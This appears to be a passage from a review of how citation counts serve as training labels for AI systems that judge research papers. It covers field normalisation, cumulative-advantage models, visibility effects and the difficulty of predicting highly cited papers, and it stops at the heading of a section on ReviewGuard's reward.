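A reference also counts only if the database can match it to a record. According to *Change of perspective*, an overview of research on cited references, humanities papers cite 23.07 works on average, but Web of Science, one of the main citation databases, links only 2.41 of them. In a humanities field of constant size, the average paper would therefore show about 2.4 citations there, however much other scholars used it. Waltman's *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) attributes the poor coverage to the importance of books and national journals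 in these fields. It also notes gaps in the coverage of conference papers, which matter most in computer science and engineering. Li and Jacobson trained their citation predictor, MIRAI, on even narrower data. They count only citations from one arXiv paper to another, so they miss citations from biologists who use a method but publish only in journals.

Fields also differ in how quickly citations arrive. Waltman's review describes a study of Italian papers in which two or three years of citations seemed enough for a robust indicator in every science except mathematics. Another study recommended at least five years of citations for space research. Comparing recent papers across fields therefore puts slower fields at a disadvantage.

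### Ratios, percentiles and co-citation

The most common normalised score is a ratio:

normalised score = citations / average citations of papers of the same field, year and document type

A score of 1 is average. Document types, such as research articles and reviews, are scored separately because reviews usually attract more citations. A mathematics paper with 10 citations can score much higher than a biochemistry paper with 25, since the average biochemistry paper has about ten times as many citations as the average mathematics paper, according to Waltman's review.

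Ratios remove most of the difference between broad fields. *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality* attributes 14 per cent of all citation inequality to differences in citing practices between fields, and a closely related adjustment cut that share to about 2 per cent. However, *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (Waltman and van Eck, 2018) reports an objection to testing a normalised score with the same list of fields used to produce it. Such a test can't detect differences within those fields.

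The main weakness of the ratio is that a few papers can dominate the average. If nine papers have 5 citations each and a tenth has 155, the average is 20 and the nine ordinary papers all score 0.25. The logarithms that Thelwall and colleagues used in their comparison with expert grades reduce this problem. Percentile ranks avoid it by using only a paper's position among its peers:

percentile = 100 × (rank − 0.5) / number of papers in the same field and year

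A paper's percentile is based on its rank from least to most cited, so the 190th of 200 papers is at about the 95th percentile. Percentiles ignore how many more citations one paper has than another. In the field of ten papers, the one with 155 citations would have the same percentile if it had 6. Many papers also have the same count, so a cut-off meant to select the top 10 per cent usually selects somewhat more or fewer, and the error differs between fields.

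The Relative Citation Ratio (RCR) does without a fixed list of fields. Hutchins, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, developed it at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They define a paper's field as its co-citation network, meaning all the papers that appear alongside it in other papers' reference lists. The calculation is:

RCR = paper's citations per year / expected citations per year

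expected citations per year = a + b × average citation rate of the journals in the co-citation network

The values of a and b come from fitting this line to NIH-funded papers from the same year, so that their average RCR is 1. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.6 and the journals average 5 citations a year. The expected rate is then 4 citations a year, and a paper with 40 citations in five years, or 8 a year, has an RCR of 2.

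Hutchins and colleagues found evidence that co-citation is a sensible way to identify a paper's peers. They compared the wording of 1,397 papers with that of other papers, and it was more similar within co-citation networks than within journals. Each new citation adds about 18 papers to a paper's network, so even a lightly cited paper soon has a sizeable comparison group.

Janssens, Goodman and colleagues (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the algorithm behind the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, questioned whether those papers are really peers. On average, 80 per cent of the papers in a network had been cited alongside the original paper only once. Their earlier work had found that most papers cited together so rarely were on different topics. They also argued that the expected citation rate is in effect an average of journal impact factors, which the RCR was supposed to replace. Because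 that rate reflects citations in a paper's first two years, they said, it is too high for old papers that people have stopped citing. Hutchins, Hoppe and colleagues (2017), in *Additional support for RCR*, called the specific concerns unfounded but agreed that any citation measure is unreliable for very recent papers.

Hutchins and colleagues reported a strong correlation between the RCR and expert opinion. But Waltman and van Eck cite a later study in which the correlation was "only low to medium" and other normalised scores did about as well. The dispute over who counts as a peer matters a great deal for training labels, while the one over old papers matters little if both papers in a pair are the same age.

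### How a boundary reverses a label

Dividing two citation counts by the same average can't change which is larger, and percentiles within one group also keep the papers in order. Normalisation therefore changes a preference label only when the two papers have different comparison groups. Suppose paper A has 40 citations in a subfield that averages 50, and paper B has 12 in a subfield that averages 6. The table compares the results when a classification separates the subfields and when it combines them into one category that averages 20.

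| Paper | Citations | Subfield average | Score within subfield | Score within joint category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

B ranks higher when each paper is compared with its own subfield, because A is below average and B has twice the usual number of citations. In the joint category, A ranks far higher. If both papers were in the same arXiv subcategory and had similar dates, Tong and colleagues' rules would accept the pair with A as the better paper, because A has 28 more citations than B, a gap equal to 70 per cent of A's count.

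In this example, A's subfield averages 8.3 times as many citations as B's, so the two methods disagree whenever A has more citations than B but less than 8.3 times as many. Developers require a wide citation gap to get cleaner labels, but this doesn't help unless the gap is wider than the difference between the subfields.

A model can score well on such pairs without judging the papers. Imagine a category made up equally of papers from a busy subfield and a quiet one. Half of all random pairs will contain one paper from each, and suppose the paper from the busy subfield wins 90 per cent of those. A model that always picks the busy subfield, and guesses when both papers come from the same one, will be right 70 per cent of the time:

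0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Tong and colleagues' judge has learned more than which topics attract citations, since training still improved its accuracy when they matched papers by topic. But their main training labels reward knowing which topics are popular as well as judging papers within a topic. They also required one paper in each pair to lead by at least eight citations, which favours fields where papers are cited often. Few pairs can qualify in a field where most papers never reach eight citations, which may partly explain why mathematics supplied only 4 per cent of the training pairs.

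### What developers have chosen

Li and Jacobson decided against normalising for field or year when they trained MIRAI. They considered the field labels in their data too coarse, and thought a single label was often wrong for work that crosses disciplines. They expected the model to get enough information about a paper's field from its title and abstract. They also thought MIRAI's fixed citation periods and use of publication dates already accounted for most of the effect of a paper's age.

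Ioannidis, Boyack and Wouters (2016) show in *Citation Metrics* that adjusting citation counts by calendar year is noisy for new work. By March 2016, a paper from January 2015 had had 14 months to collect citations and one from December 2015 only three, but a yearly average treats them alike. Counting citations over a fixed period after publication handles this problem better.

Information about a paper's field helps a model predict its citation count, but the prediction then includes the field's citation advantage. Li and Jacobson list the 20 papers from April 2025 to April 2026 for which MIRAI predicts the most citations over five years. All 20 are about AI models or the data for training them, although the collection also covers physics and mathematics. The list may prove accurate as a forecast, but it would be hard to defend as a list of the year's best research. A developer could correct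 for this afterwards by comparing each prediction with the average prediction for similar papers. Li and Jacobson do something similar when they generate ideas, by choosing promising new papers from the top 5 per cent within a broad field.

*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rate machine-learning papers in line with their later citations. The original reward divides a paper's citations by five to get a target rating, with a maximum of 10, so a paper with 50 citations gets the top target rating whatever its area or year. For comparison, *ReviewGuard* also trained a second version on citation percentiles within the paper's area and year. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each version's ratings and two outcomes, for papers that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere.

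| Training target | Percentile within area and year (2,365 papers) | Raw citations (1,000 most cited) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw citations | 0.623 | 0.776 |
| Percentiles | 0.641 | 0.761 |

Each version did slightly better on the outcome it had trained for. Rasool and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so the gaps of 0.018 and 0.015 could be due to chance. Even if they are real, they are weak evidence of how much normalisation matters in general, because all the papers are about machine learning and the classification has only five areas. One area covers all language research, so percentiles within it can't correct for the popularity of a topic such as prompting.

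*From Node2Vec to GPT-based GraphRAG* (Vital, Silva and Amancio, 2026) compares papers within a journal rather than within a field. Most of its data comes from one materials-science journal, and its models predict whether a paper will be among that journal's most cited, with cut-offs from the top 10 to the top 50 per cent. It compares papers at the same number of years after publication, because the growth of science inflates newer papers' counts. Comparing within a journal works reasonably well when the journal is specialised, but the method was also tested on *PNAS*, which publishes research from across the sciences, so the comparison group there mixes fields with very different citation habits.

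Journals also differ in standard. If each paper is compared only with others in its own journal, an average paper in a leading journal gets the same score as an average paper in a weak one. Waltman and van Eck describe an analysis of the UK's research assessment in which scores normalised by journal hardly correlated with peer review, while scores normalised by field correlated significantly.

### What remains inside a field

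Popular topics keep much of their advantage after normalisation by field, because even a well-defined field contains several topics, some more heavily cited than others. A study cited in Waltman's review found large differences in citation habits within single medical categories. Preference pairs drawn from such a category will still favour papers in the more heavily cited specialities.

Citation counts also depend on the type of paper. Rasool and colleagues note that applied papers and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) typically gather more citations than theoretical work of comparable quality. Anyone who tests a system on a benchmark has to cite it, whereas a theorem may influence researchers who never cite it. If a developer matches papers only by subject and date, the model can learn to favour proposals for benchmarks, datasets and surveys.

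Adjusting for article type is not always right. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that many high-quality reviews deserve their extra citations because they contribute more than most original studies, while other reviews spread unfounded opinions and are cited just as widely. A developer will therefore undervalue the good reviews by comparing them only with other reviews, or overvalue the bad ones by comparing them with all papers.

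Interdisciplinary papers have no obvious comparison group. Take a paper with 16 citations that belongs equally to a mathematical field averaging 5 and a biological field averaging 20. It scores 3.2 as mathematics and 0.8 as biology, so the choice of label decides whether it is outstanding or below average. A standard compromise uses the harmonic average of the two expected counts:

expected citations = 2 / (1/5 + 1/20) = 8

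The paper then scores 2.0, which is also the average of its two separate scores. But this assumes the database lists both fields, and many classifications allow only one per paper.

Methods that find a paper's peers through its citations have a different problem, because they can lower a paper's normalised score when researchers in a distant field start using it, even though its importance has probably grown. Ioannidis and colleagues explain that this can happen if the new field has high citation counts, since the paper's expected count may then rise faster than its actual count. Such falls seem to be rare. In an assessment of 200,000 papers, the RCR had dropped by 0.1 for only 0.2 per cent.

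### How fine should a field be?

A finer classification would fix the labels for papers A and B, but there is no natural place to stop subdividing. Waltman and van Eck give an example from their own subject. Papers in scientometrics, the statistical study of science, get more citations than papers in library science, so one might separate the two. Within scientometrics, papers on citation analysis get more than papers on co-authorship, and within citation analysis, data-based papers may get more than theoretical ones. If every such difference is treated as bias and removed, eventually "there is no signal left". They call the choice of level "a normative decision", meaning that it depends on what the comparison is for and data alone can't settle it.

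The choice of field classification affects even averages over many papers. Waltman and van Eck scored 130 research groups at a European university, each with at least 50 papers, using one classification with about 250 fields and another with about 4,000. For 14.6 per cent of the groups, the share of papers in the top 10 per cent of their field differed by more than five percentage points between the two. A preference label is even more sensitive to this choice because it compares only two papers.

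Citation averages for narrow fields are also noisy. If the standard deviation of citations is twice the average, the standard error of the average is 10 per cent with 400 papers but 40 per cent with 25. In the smaller field, a few unusual papers could substantially change another paper's score.

The more serious objection is that some topics are more important than others. Ioannidis and colleagues find it implausible that all fields contribute equally to knowledge, and they point out that the best scientists tend to move towards particular questions. They also argue that a paper in the top 10 per cent in a year of great progress may matter more than one in the top 1 per cent in a stagnant year. Normalisation gives every field and every year the same average, so it removes differences in importance along with differences in citation habits.

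One way to separate the two is to correct for reference lists directly. In citing-side normalisation, a citation from a paper with r references counts as 1/r. If the papers citing A have 50 references each and those citing B have 15, the scores are:

A: 40 × 1/50 = 0.8

B: 12 × 1/15 = 0.8

The two papers tie under citing-side scoring, although raw counts favoured A and subfield averages favoured B. This method removes the effect of long reference lists without assuming that the two subfields matter equally. It doesn't remove the effect of a subfield's growth, and A's subfield may be growing because its question is important or because it is fashionable. Waltman's review found no agreement on whether citing-side scores work better than the usual kind.

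If every training pair comes from one narrow topic, a model may learn which approaches to a problem succeed, but it gets no direct evidence about which problems deserve attention, which it needs in order to choose research questions. Pairs that span several topics provide that evidence, but it is mixed with differences in reference lists, growth and database coverage. A developer could use narrow pairs to teach the choice of approach and ask experts to compare the topics themselves. This would need far fewer expert judgments than labelling individual papers, because there are far fewer topics than papers.

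## How much of a citation count comes from visibility?

Two papers on the same narrow topic can be equally good and the same age but get very different citation counts because more researchers happened to notice one of them. Comparing papers within a field does not correct for this. How much it harms a citation-trained model depends on why one paper was more visible. The model can't predict pure luck from a title and abstract, but it can learn to favor the kinds of paper that regularly get more attention.

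### How success breeds success

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) drew mainly on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates said that when a famous scientist and an unknown one wrote a paper together, or made the same discovery separately, the famous one got most of the credit. Merton took their word seriously because they were the ones who gained from this.

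Merton also thought the effect influenced what scientists read. A typical chemist read about 0.5 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, so chemists needed some way to choose. In a study of psychologists, the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 per cent of decisions about which articles to read. Merton therefore proposed that the same contribution is more visible when an eminent scientist makes it.

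A famous name can be a sensible guide to which papers matter. The laureates believed that taste in choosing important problems mattered most in their work, and many of them left minor results unpublished. But a name can also mislead reviewers. A committee of the British Association once rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh after his name had come off the manuscript, then found merit in it when they learned it was his. Merton conceded that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees behaved this way.

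Merton was writing about scientists. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied the idea to papers and gave it a mathematical form. Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), represents each paper as an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing a red ball means that the paper gets a citation, and another red ball goes into the urn. After n citations, the chance of one more is:

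(n + 1) / (n + 2)

In the simplest version, each paper's run ends when the first black ball is drawn. Of N identical papers, on average N/(n + 1) get at least n citations. With 1,000 papers, 500 get none, about 91 get ten or more, and about ten get 100 or more. So citation counts can be very unequal even if every paper is equally good.

Real citation counts are also very unequal, but that doesn't prove Price's process produced them. *Learning the mechanisms of network growth* (2024) points out that a similar distribution appears without any cumulative advantage if the papers' own appeal is unequal enough. More direct evidence comes from how fast papers gain citations. According to *Scale-free identity* (2024), most studies find that papers gain citations at a rate proportional to the number they already have. Price's theory assumes this rule, but the pattern has two possible explanations.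 Past citations may attract new ones, or good papers may keep getting cited for the same reasons they were cited before.

### Two equal papers

Under the first explanation, equally good papers could get different training labels. Suppose papers A and B are equally good and start with one citation each, since Price suggests counting a paper's publication as its first citation. Each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far. The first new citation is equally likely to go to either paper. If A gets it, A leads 2–1 and has a two-thirds chance of getting the next. After two new citations, the scores 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3 are equally likely.

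The same is true at every later stage. Suppose A has received a new citations and B has received b. The probability of any one order in which this could happen, and the number of such orders, are:

probability of one order = a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

number of orders = (a + b)! / (a! × b!)

Multiplying them gives 1/(a + b + 1), which depends only on the total number of new citations, so every split of that total is equally likely. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

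One paper has at least twice as many citations as the other if A's share is above two-thirds or below one-third, which happens with probability 2/3. Tong and colleagues accept a training pair when the gap is at least 30 per cent of the higher count. That requires one paper to have a share of at least 1/1.7, or about 59 per cent:

2 × (1 − 1/1.7) ≈ 0.82

Once the papers have enough citations to also meet the minimum gap of eight, about four-fifths of such pairs would qualify for training, even though neither paper is better. If an independent coin toss decided which paper received each new citation, only about 9 per cent of pairs would qualify by the time they had 100 citations between them. In fewer than one pair in a thousand would one paper have at least twice as many citations as the other.

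The urn exaggerates this effect, however, because researchers also find papers through searches, conferences and colleagues, whether or not anyone has cited them. If each paper starts with ten imaginary citations to allow for this, the chance of a 30 per cent gap in the long run falls from 82 to about 43 per cent. Papers also age and eventually stop attracting citations, which the urn leaves out.

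### Fitness, ageing and attachment

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined cumulative advantage with ageing and with differences between papers. In their model, the chance that a paper gets its next citation is proportional to three things multiplied together:

fitness × citations so far × ageing

The second term, preferential attachment, plays the same role as the extra red balls in Price's urn. The ageing term rises to a peak and then slowly declines as later work absorbs the paper's ideas. Fitness represents how new and important other researchers consider the paper.

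The model gives a simple formula for the number of citations a paper will ever receive. If λ is its fitness relative to other papers, and a typical paper has 30 references, then:

lifetime citations = 30 × (e^λ − 1)

If past citations attracted no new ones, the total would be only 30 × λ. Comparing the two totals gives one estimate of how much of a citation count comes from visibility.

| Relative fitness | Lifetime citations | Without attachment | Share due to attachment |
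|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 51.5 | 30 | 42% |
| 2 | 192 | 60 | 69% |
| 3 | 573 | 90 | 84% |

Attachment hardly matters for papers with few citations. Wang and colleagues calculate that it becomes noticeable at about 8.5 lifetime citations. For highly cited papers, it accounts for most of the total. Yet in this formula, attachment widens the fitter paper's lead and never reverses it. Doubling fitness from 1 to 2 multiplies lifetime citations by 3.7 with attachment and by 2 without it, but a preference pair records only which paper has more, so the label is the same. This helps the case for citation training, since a large visibility effect can leave most labels intact.

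The weak point is the definition of fitness. Wang and colleagues say they avoid judging a paper's intrinsic value and treat fitness as "a collective measure capturing the community's response to a work". A famous author or a fashionable topic could raise that response as much as a good idea. The model also estimates fitness from a paper's citation history, so early citations gained by luck can look like high fitness. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) found that the model predicts long-term citations very well for some classes of paper, but lists the reputations of authors and journals among the influences that such a model can't describe.

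Wang and colleagues looked at one kind of visibility, the prominence of the journal. They chose papers of similar fitness from *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*, whose impact factors in 1992 were about 34, 10 and 3. The *Cell* papers had slightly more citations after two to four years, but by year 20 the three groups had similar totals. A prominent journal may therefore bring citations sooner without bringing many more of them. However, some of this convergence follows from how they chose the papers, since papers with the same estimated fitness should have similar totals if the model fits.

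### Changing visibility without changing the work

Experiments can separate visibility from quality by making the same work more or less prominent. In the best-known one, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants couldn't see what others had chosen. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" and showed them how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

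Seeing the download counts made the most popular songs more popular and success harder to predict. One song ranked 26th among people who didn't see the counts, but first in one group that did and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The effect on citations may be smaller because scientists have stronger reasons than music listeners to examine what they choose.

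*Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) tested whether an author's status affects citations. It compared papers that scientists had published before becoming Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, a prestigious appointment in biomedical research, with similar papers by scientists who were not appointed. The appointment could not change the quality of papers already published, so a rise in their citations afterwards would point to the author's new status. Citations did rise, but the effect was small and short-lived. It was larger for papers whose quality was harder to judge and for scientists who had been less prominent. The appointed scientists were already successful, however, so the study provides little evidence about the citation gap between famous and unknown authors.

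A paper's position in a list has a clearer effect. arXiv announces new papers every day in order of submission, and some authors time their submissions to appear at the top. *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (Asif-ul Haque and Paul Ginsparg, 2009) separated those papers from others that reached first place by accident. In astrophysics, the papers that were first by accident had a median citation count 44 per cent higher than papers further down the list. In two areas of theoretical particle physics, the medians were 38 and 71 per cent higher.

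Economics papers show a similar effect. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails its subscribers a weekly list of new working papers in an effectively random order. *It's Good to Be First* (2017), by Daniel Feenberg, Ina Ganguli, Patrick Gaulé and Jonathan Gruber, found that readers were about 30 per cent more likely to view, download and later cite the paper listed first.

An advantage of 44 per cent is just enough to create a training label. If two equal papers would each have had 40 citations, appearing first in a list would raise one paper's count to about 58. The gap of 18 would be 31 per cent of the higher count, below the 50 per cent minimum in Tong and colleagues' main test. The direct effect on training data is also limited, because few papers appear first in a list.

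Randomised trials have produced conflicting results on whether social-media promotion increases citations. In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?* (2021), Jessica Luc and colleagues took 112 articles on heart and chest surgery and promoted a random half of them on Twitter. After a year, the promoted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others. Trevor Branch and colleagues ran a larger and longer trial, *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024). From each set of five articles in the same month's issue of a life-science journal, they tweeted about one, which gave them 110 promoted articles and 440 controls. Downloads of the promoted articles immediately rose to between 2.6 and 3.9 times those of the controls. After three years, the promoted articles had 7 to 12 per cent more citations, depending on the database,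 but the difference was not statistically significant.

The second trial deserves more weight because it was larger and followed the articles for longer. Its results don't rule out a modest effect, but a fourfold difference like the one in the surgery trial is unlikely to be typical. Extra readers evidently don't always lead to extra citations, perhaps because many people who open a paper are not writing anything that would cite it.

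### Luck that a model can't learn

Luck is less of a problem for training than the urn example suggests. If one of two equally good papers gets more citations by chance, nothing in their abstracts predicts which one, so the resulting errors are random and average out over many pairs.

The accuracy of a trained judge also limits how much luck the test labels can contain. Suppose luck alone decided the label in a share u of the pairs. Even a perfect judge of papers would expect to get half of those wrong, so its accuracy could be at most:

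1 − u/2

Tong and colleagues' 30B judge scored 83.1 per cent on the papers from 2025, whose final citation counts it could not have memorised. That score implies that u was at most about 34 per cent, give or take five points for sampling error. The judge could therefore, in principle, work out the order of at least three-fifths of the pairs from titles, abstracts and dates.

This bound applies only to pairs in which one paper has at least twice as many citations as the other, because all the test pairs are of this kind. Luck probably decides a larger share of the closer pairs, which Tong and colleagues also use for training. The order can also be predictable without reflecting quality, for instance when one paper's topic is more fashionable.

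A model can also learn patterns that come from luck. In the music experiment, different songs did well in each world, but we have only one history of science to learn from. Suppose two lines of research were equally promising in 2015, and one took off because an influential laboratory happened to adopt it. Thousands of papers in that line would gain citations together. The same luck would affect all their labels, so adding more pairs would not average it out, and a model trained on them would learn to rate that line of research as better.

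### Visibility that a model can learn

Fashionable topics are the most obvious source of visibility that a model could learn, since every abstract reveals its topic. Abstracts can also carry traces of their authors' advantages. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) finds that authors with feminine first names receive fewer citations in almost all groups of disciplines, after controlling for how much they publish. The study is observational, so other differences between the authors' papers could explain part of the gap. Scientific Judge isn't given authors' names, but if women and men tend to work on different topics, it could learn to undervalue the topics women choose. In particle physics, abstracts often name the experiment, which can identify a collaboration with thousands of members who may cite one another's work.

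Tong and colleagues built two tests to measure how much of their judge's success such cues explain. The first has 541 pairs of computer science papers. Both papers in a pair have the same university researcher as an author, appeared in the same three months and have the same arXiv subcategories. One has at least 12 more citations than the other, and the gap is at least half of the higher count. Since the papers share a prominent author, that author's fame can't explain why one was cited more, but other co-authors' fame could.

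The second test has 245 pairs of papers with similar content. Tong and colleagues used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, then paired papers from the same year and subcategory whose numbers were close. The median gap within a pair was 64 citations. A judge that knew only which broad topics were popular would do little better than chance on these pairs.

Citation training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points for both Qwen models on both tests, which is good evidence that the judge learned something beyond an author's fame or a broad topic's popularity. The 30B model gained a similar amount, 10.1 points, on the computer science pairs in the main test. The 4B model gained 20.6 points on those pairs, so at least two-fifths of its benefit disappeared when the papers shared an author. Some of that drop may come from the narrower gaps that the author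 test allows, but the smaller model may also have relied more on easy cues.

The tests leave some doubt. Tong and colleagues kept papers from their main test pool out of the author test, but they don't describe removing training papers, which came from the same years. The judge may have trained on some of the papers in the 541 pairs. The topic test doesn't have this problem, because its papers come from a pool that they excluded from training. But papers with similar abstracts can still differ in how fashionable they are. For example, two papers may both improve image recognition, but only one may use a method that is becoming popular. Neither test controls for where a paper appeared, which can affect how many people see it.

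In *LLM4Impact*, Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) present a system that predicts a paper's citations over five years from its text, date, authors, institutions, venue and references. To test the influence of venue and authors, they took 20 computer science papers and changed one piece of information at a time, keeping the rest the same. Changing the venue affected the predictions most, and changing the authors had a much smaller effect.

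Venues select papers as well as publicising them, so acceptance by a leading conference is also evidence that reviewers liked the work. The result therefore doesn't show that moving a paper to a better venue would earn it that many more citations. It shows that a citation predictor will rely heavily on venue if venue is among its inputs. A developer who wants to train a model to judge ideas should therefore hide the venue, as Tong and colleagues do. Authors seem to matter less, which fits the small effect of the Howard Hughes appointments, though 20 papers are too few to be sure.

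Cao and colleagues also altered the abstracts. Shuffling the sentences lowered the larger version's five-year prediction by only about one citation. Cutting the abstract to its first sentence lowered it by 48 citations, replacing it with generic text lowered it by 59, and substituting another paper's abstract lowered it by 35. The system uses what an abstract says, but replacing an abstract changes both the topic and the idea. A better test would keep the topic fixed and replace a good idea with a weak one.

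Visibility can also change after a model has learned from it, especially if AI systems help create it. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports that when language models choose references, they concentrate citations on fewer papers than neutral selection would.

Developers could train on pairs of papers by the same author instead of only testing on them. The author's reputation and employer would be the same for both papers, and much of the readership would overlap, so more of the difference in citations should come from the papers themselves. The main drawback is that few researchers publish two papers in the same subcategory within three months. The pairs would come mostly from prolific authors with large groups, so the model would learn less about the kinds of work other scientists do.

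## Can hit papers be recognised in advance?

Developers who care mainly about breakthroughs may prefer to train on labels for hit papers, the few that receive far more citations than the rest, instead of preference pairs. A manuscript contains some information about whether it will become a hit. But hits are so rare that even a good predictor wrongly flags many papers, and the definition of a hit affects which kinds of research count.

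### Which papers count

Bornmann (2014), in *How are excellent (highly cited) papers defined in bibliometrics?*, examined 305 papers on highly cited research. Of the numerical definitions, more than half took a set number of papers, such as the ten most cited. Just under a quarter used a percentage, most often the top 1 per cent, followed by the top 10. Most of the rest set a minimum citation count, with a median of 50 overall, 189 in the life sciences and 10 in the social sciences. Bornmann prefers relative definitions, such as percentages, because fixed counts don't allow comparisons between fields or periods.

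Even the same percentage can select different papers. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) defines a hit as a paper in the top 5 per cent of its whole data set by citations over eight years. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) also uses the top 5 per cent, but within each subfield and year. Because mathematics papers collect relatively few citations, far fewer of them will count as hits under the first definition than under the second. A fixed citation threshold favours older papers. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) sets the threshold at 500 citations for papers published between 1950 and 2020, which gives the oldest papers seventy more years than the newest to reach it.

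Stricter cut-offs for hit papers seem to favour novelty more. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) compares cut-offs at the top 25, 10 and 1 per cent. Papers in areas it classes as "trendy" or "trailblazing" were more likely than other papers to be hits at every cut-off, and nearly twice as likely at the top 1 per cent. In *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026), papers that were novel only in their results had 32 per cent higher odds than the comparison group of reaching the top 10 per cent, and 43 per cent higher odds of reaching the top 1 per cent. A developer who wants novel ideas therefore has a reason to choose a strict cut-off, though it leaves fewer hits to learn from.

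The time window matters too, as two invented papers show.

| | After 3 years | After 8 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations needed for the top 5% | 25 | 60 | 100 |
| Paper A | 30 (hit) | 65 (hit) | 80 |
| Paper B | 4 | 35 | 180 (hit) |

A model trained on three-year or eight-year labels would learn to prefer A, and one trained on twenty-year labels would learn to prefer B.

### Why most flagged papers are not hits

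Suppose a model has 80 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of hits, and 80 per cent specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 80 per cent of other papers. If 50 papers in 1,000 are hits, the model flags 40 of them along with 190 of the other 950. The share of flagged papers that are hits is:

40 / (40 + 190) = 17%

The same model does much better or worse at other cut-offs.

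| Definition of a hit | Hits flagged per 1,000 papers | Other papers flagged | Share of flagged papers that are hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| Top 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Top 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Top 25% | 200 | 150 | 57% |

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. If 5 per cent of papers are hits, a model that never flags anything classifies 95 per cent of papers correctly, while the model above classifies only 80 per cent correctly. Tests on preference pairs avoid this problem because every pair contains one better and one worse paper, but a funder looking for hits has to search through all the papers.

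A success rate of 17 per cent is still more than three times that of random selection, and a funder can raise it by flagging fewer papers. If the scores of hits and of other papers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that excludes 99 per cent of non-hits would flag about 13 hits and 10 other papers in every 1,000. More than half of the flagged papers would be hits, but the model would miss about three-quarters of all hits.

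Recent systems perform at roughly this level. Vital and colleagues, whose models predict which papers will be among a journal's most cited, report an AUC of up to 0.87, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen top paper above a randomly chosen other one. Under the same bell-curve assumption, this corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 79 per cent each. Prompting language models, including GPT-5.5, gave the highest AUCs, and adding information about related papers often made the predictions worse. Most of the papers dated from 2009 to 2020, so the models' training data may have included evidence of which ones became famous.

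Simple signs of a promising paper also produce mostly false positives. Uzzi and colleagues compared how often pairs of journals appear together in papers' reference lists with how often they would by chance. Papers that mostly cited conventional pairings but included some unusual ones became hits 9.11 per cent of the time, compared with 2.05 per cent for papers with neither feature. That is nearly twice the average rate for all papers, but 91 per cent of papers with this mix are still not hits. They make up 6.7 per cent of all papers and account for only about 12 per cent of hits. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reproduced the advantage but found that the hit rate of such papers has been falling since the 1960s, so a model trained on old papers could give this mix too much weight.

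### DELPHI's head start

Weis and Jacobson (2021), in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, introduced DELPHI, a system for finding important biotechnology papers early. They trained it on papers from 42 journals to predict which papers will be in the top 5 per cent five years after publication, ranked by their position in a network of papers, authors and institutions. According to Nature's *Frosty reception for algorithm that predicts research papers' impact* (2021), DELPHI combines 29 metrics, including how many different researchers cite a paper and how its authors' h-indices (a measure of output and citations) change over time.

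In a test on past discoveries, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 important biotechnologies. Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* described this as judging correctly, in 19 of 20 cases, whether a paper would reach the top 5 per cent. But the figure measures only sensitivity, not how many unimportant papers DELPHI also flagged, which matters at least as much at a 5 per cent base rate.

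DELPHI also relied on data from after publication, because many of its metrics exist only once people have started citing a paper. Weis and Jacobson used data from 2018 and 2019 to make predictions about papers from 2018. By 2019, every paper in their published sample of predictions had at least 24 citations, about two-thirds had more than 100, and one had 1,040. Such a system can help an investor notice a paper that is already gaining citations, but it can't score an unpublished idea.

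Weis and Jacobson wanted DELPHI to help funders find overlooked work. MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* reports that DELPHI found more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, including 60 per cent of the "hidden gems" that a citation threshold would miss. Critics objected that its measure of impact still came mostly from citations. Daniel Koch, a biophysicist, said that such a system optimises "scientific self-reference". Ludo Waltman, a specialist in research metrics, told Nature that funding an area because of a high score would attract more researchers, who would cite one another and make the prediction "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Weis replied that funders already use worse metrics, and that DELPHI should supplement human judgment.

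Waltman also objected that a highly cited study doesn't imply that similar studies a few years later will be highly cited. A generator trained to imitate past hits could therefore propose good versions of ideas that are no longer timely.

### ReviewGuard's reward

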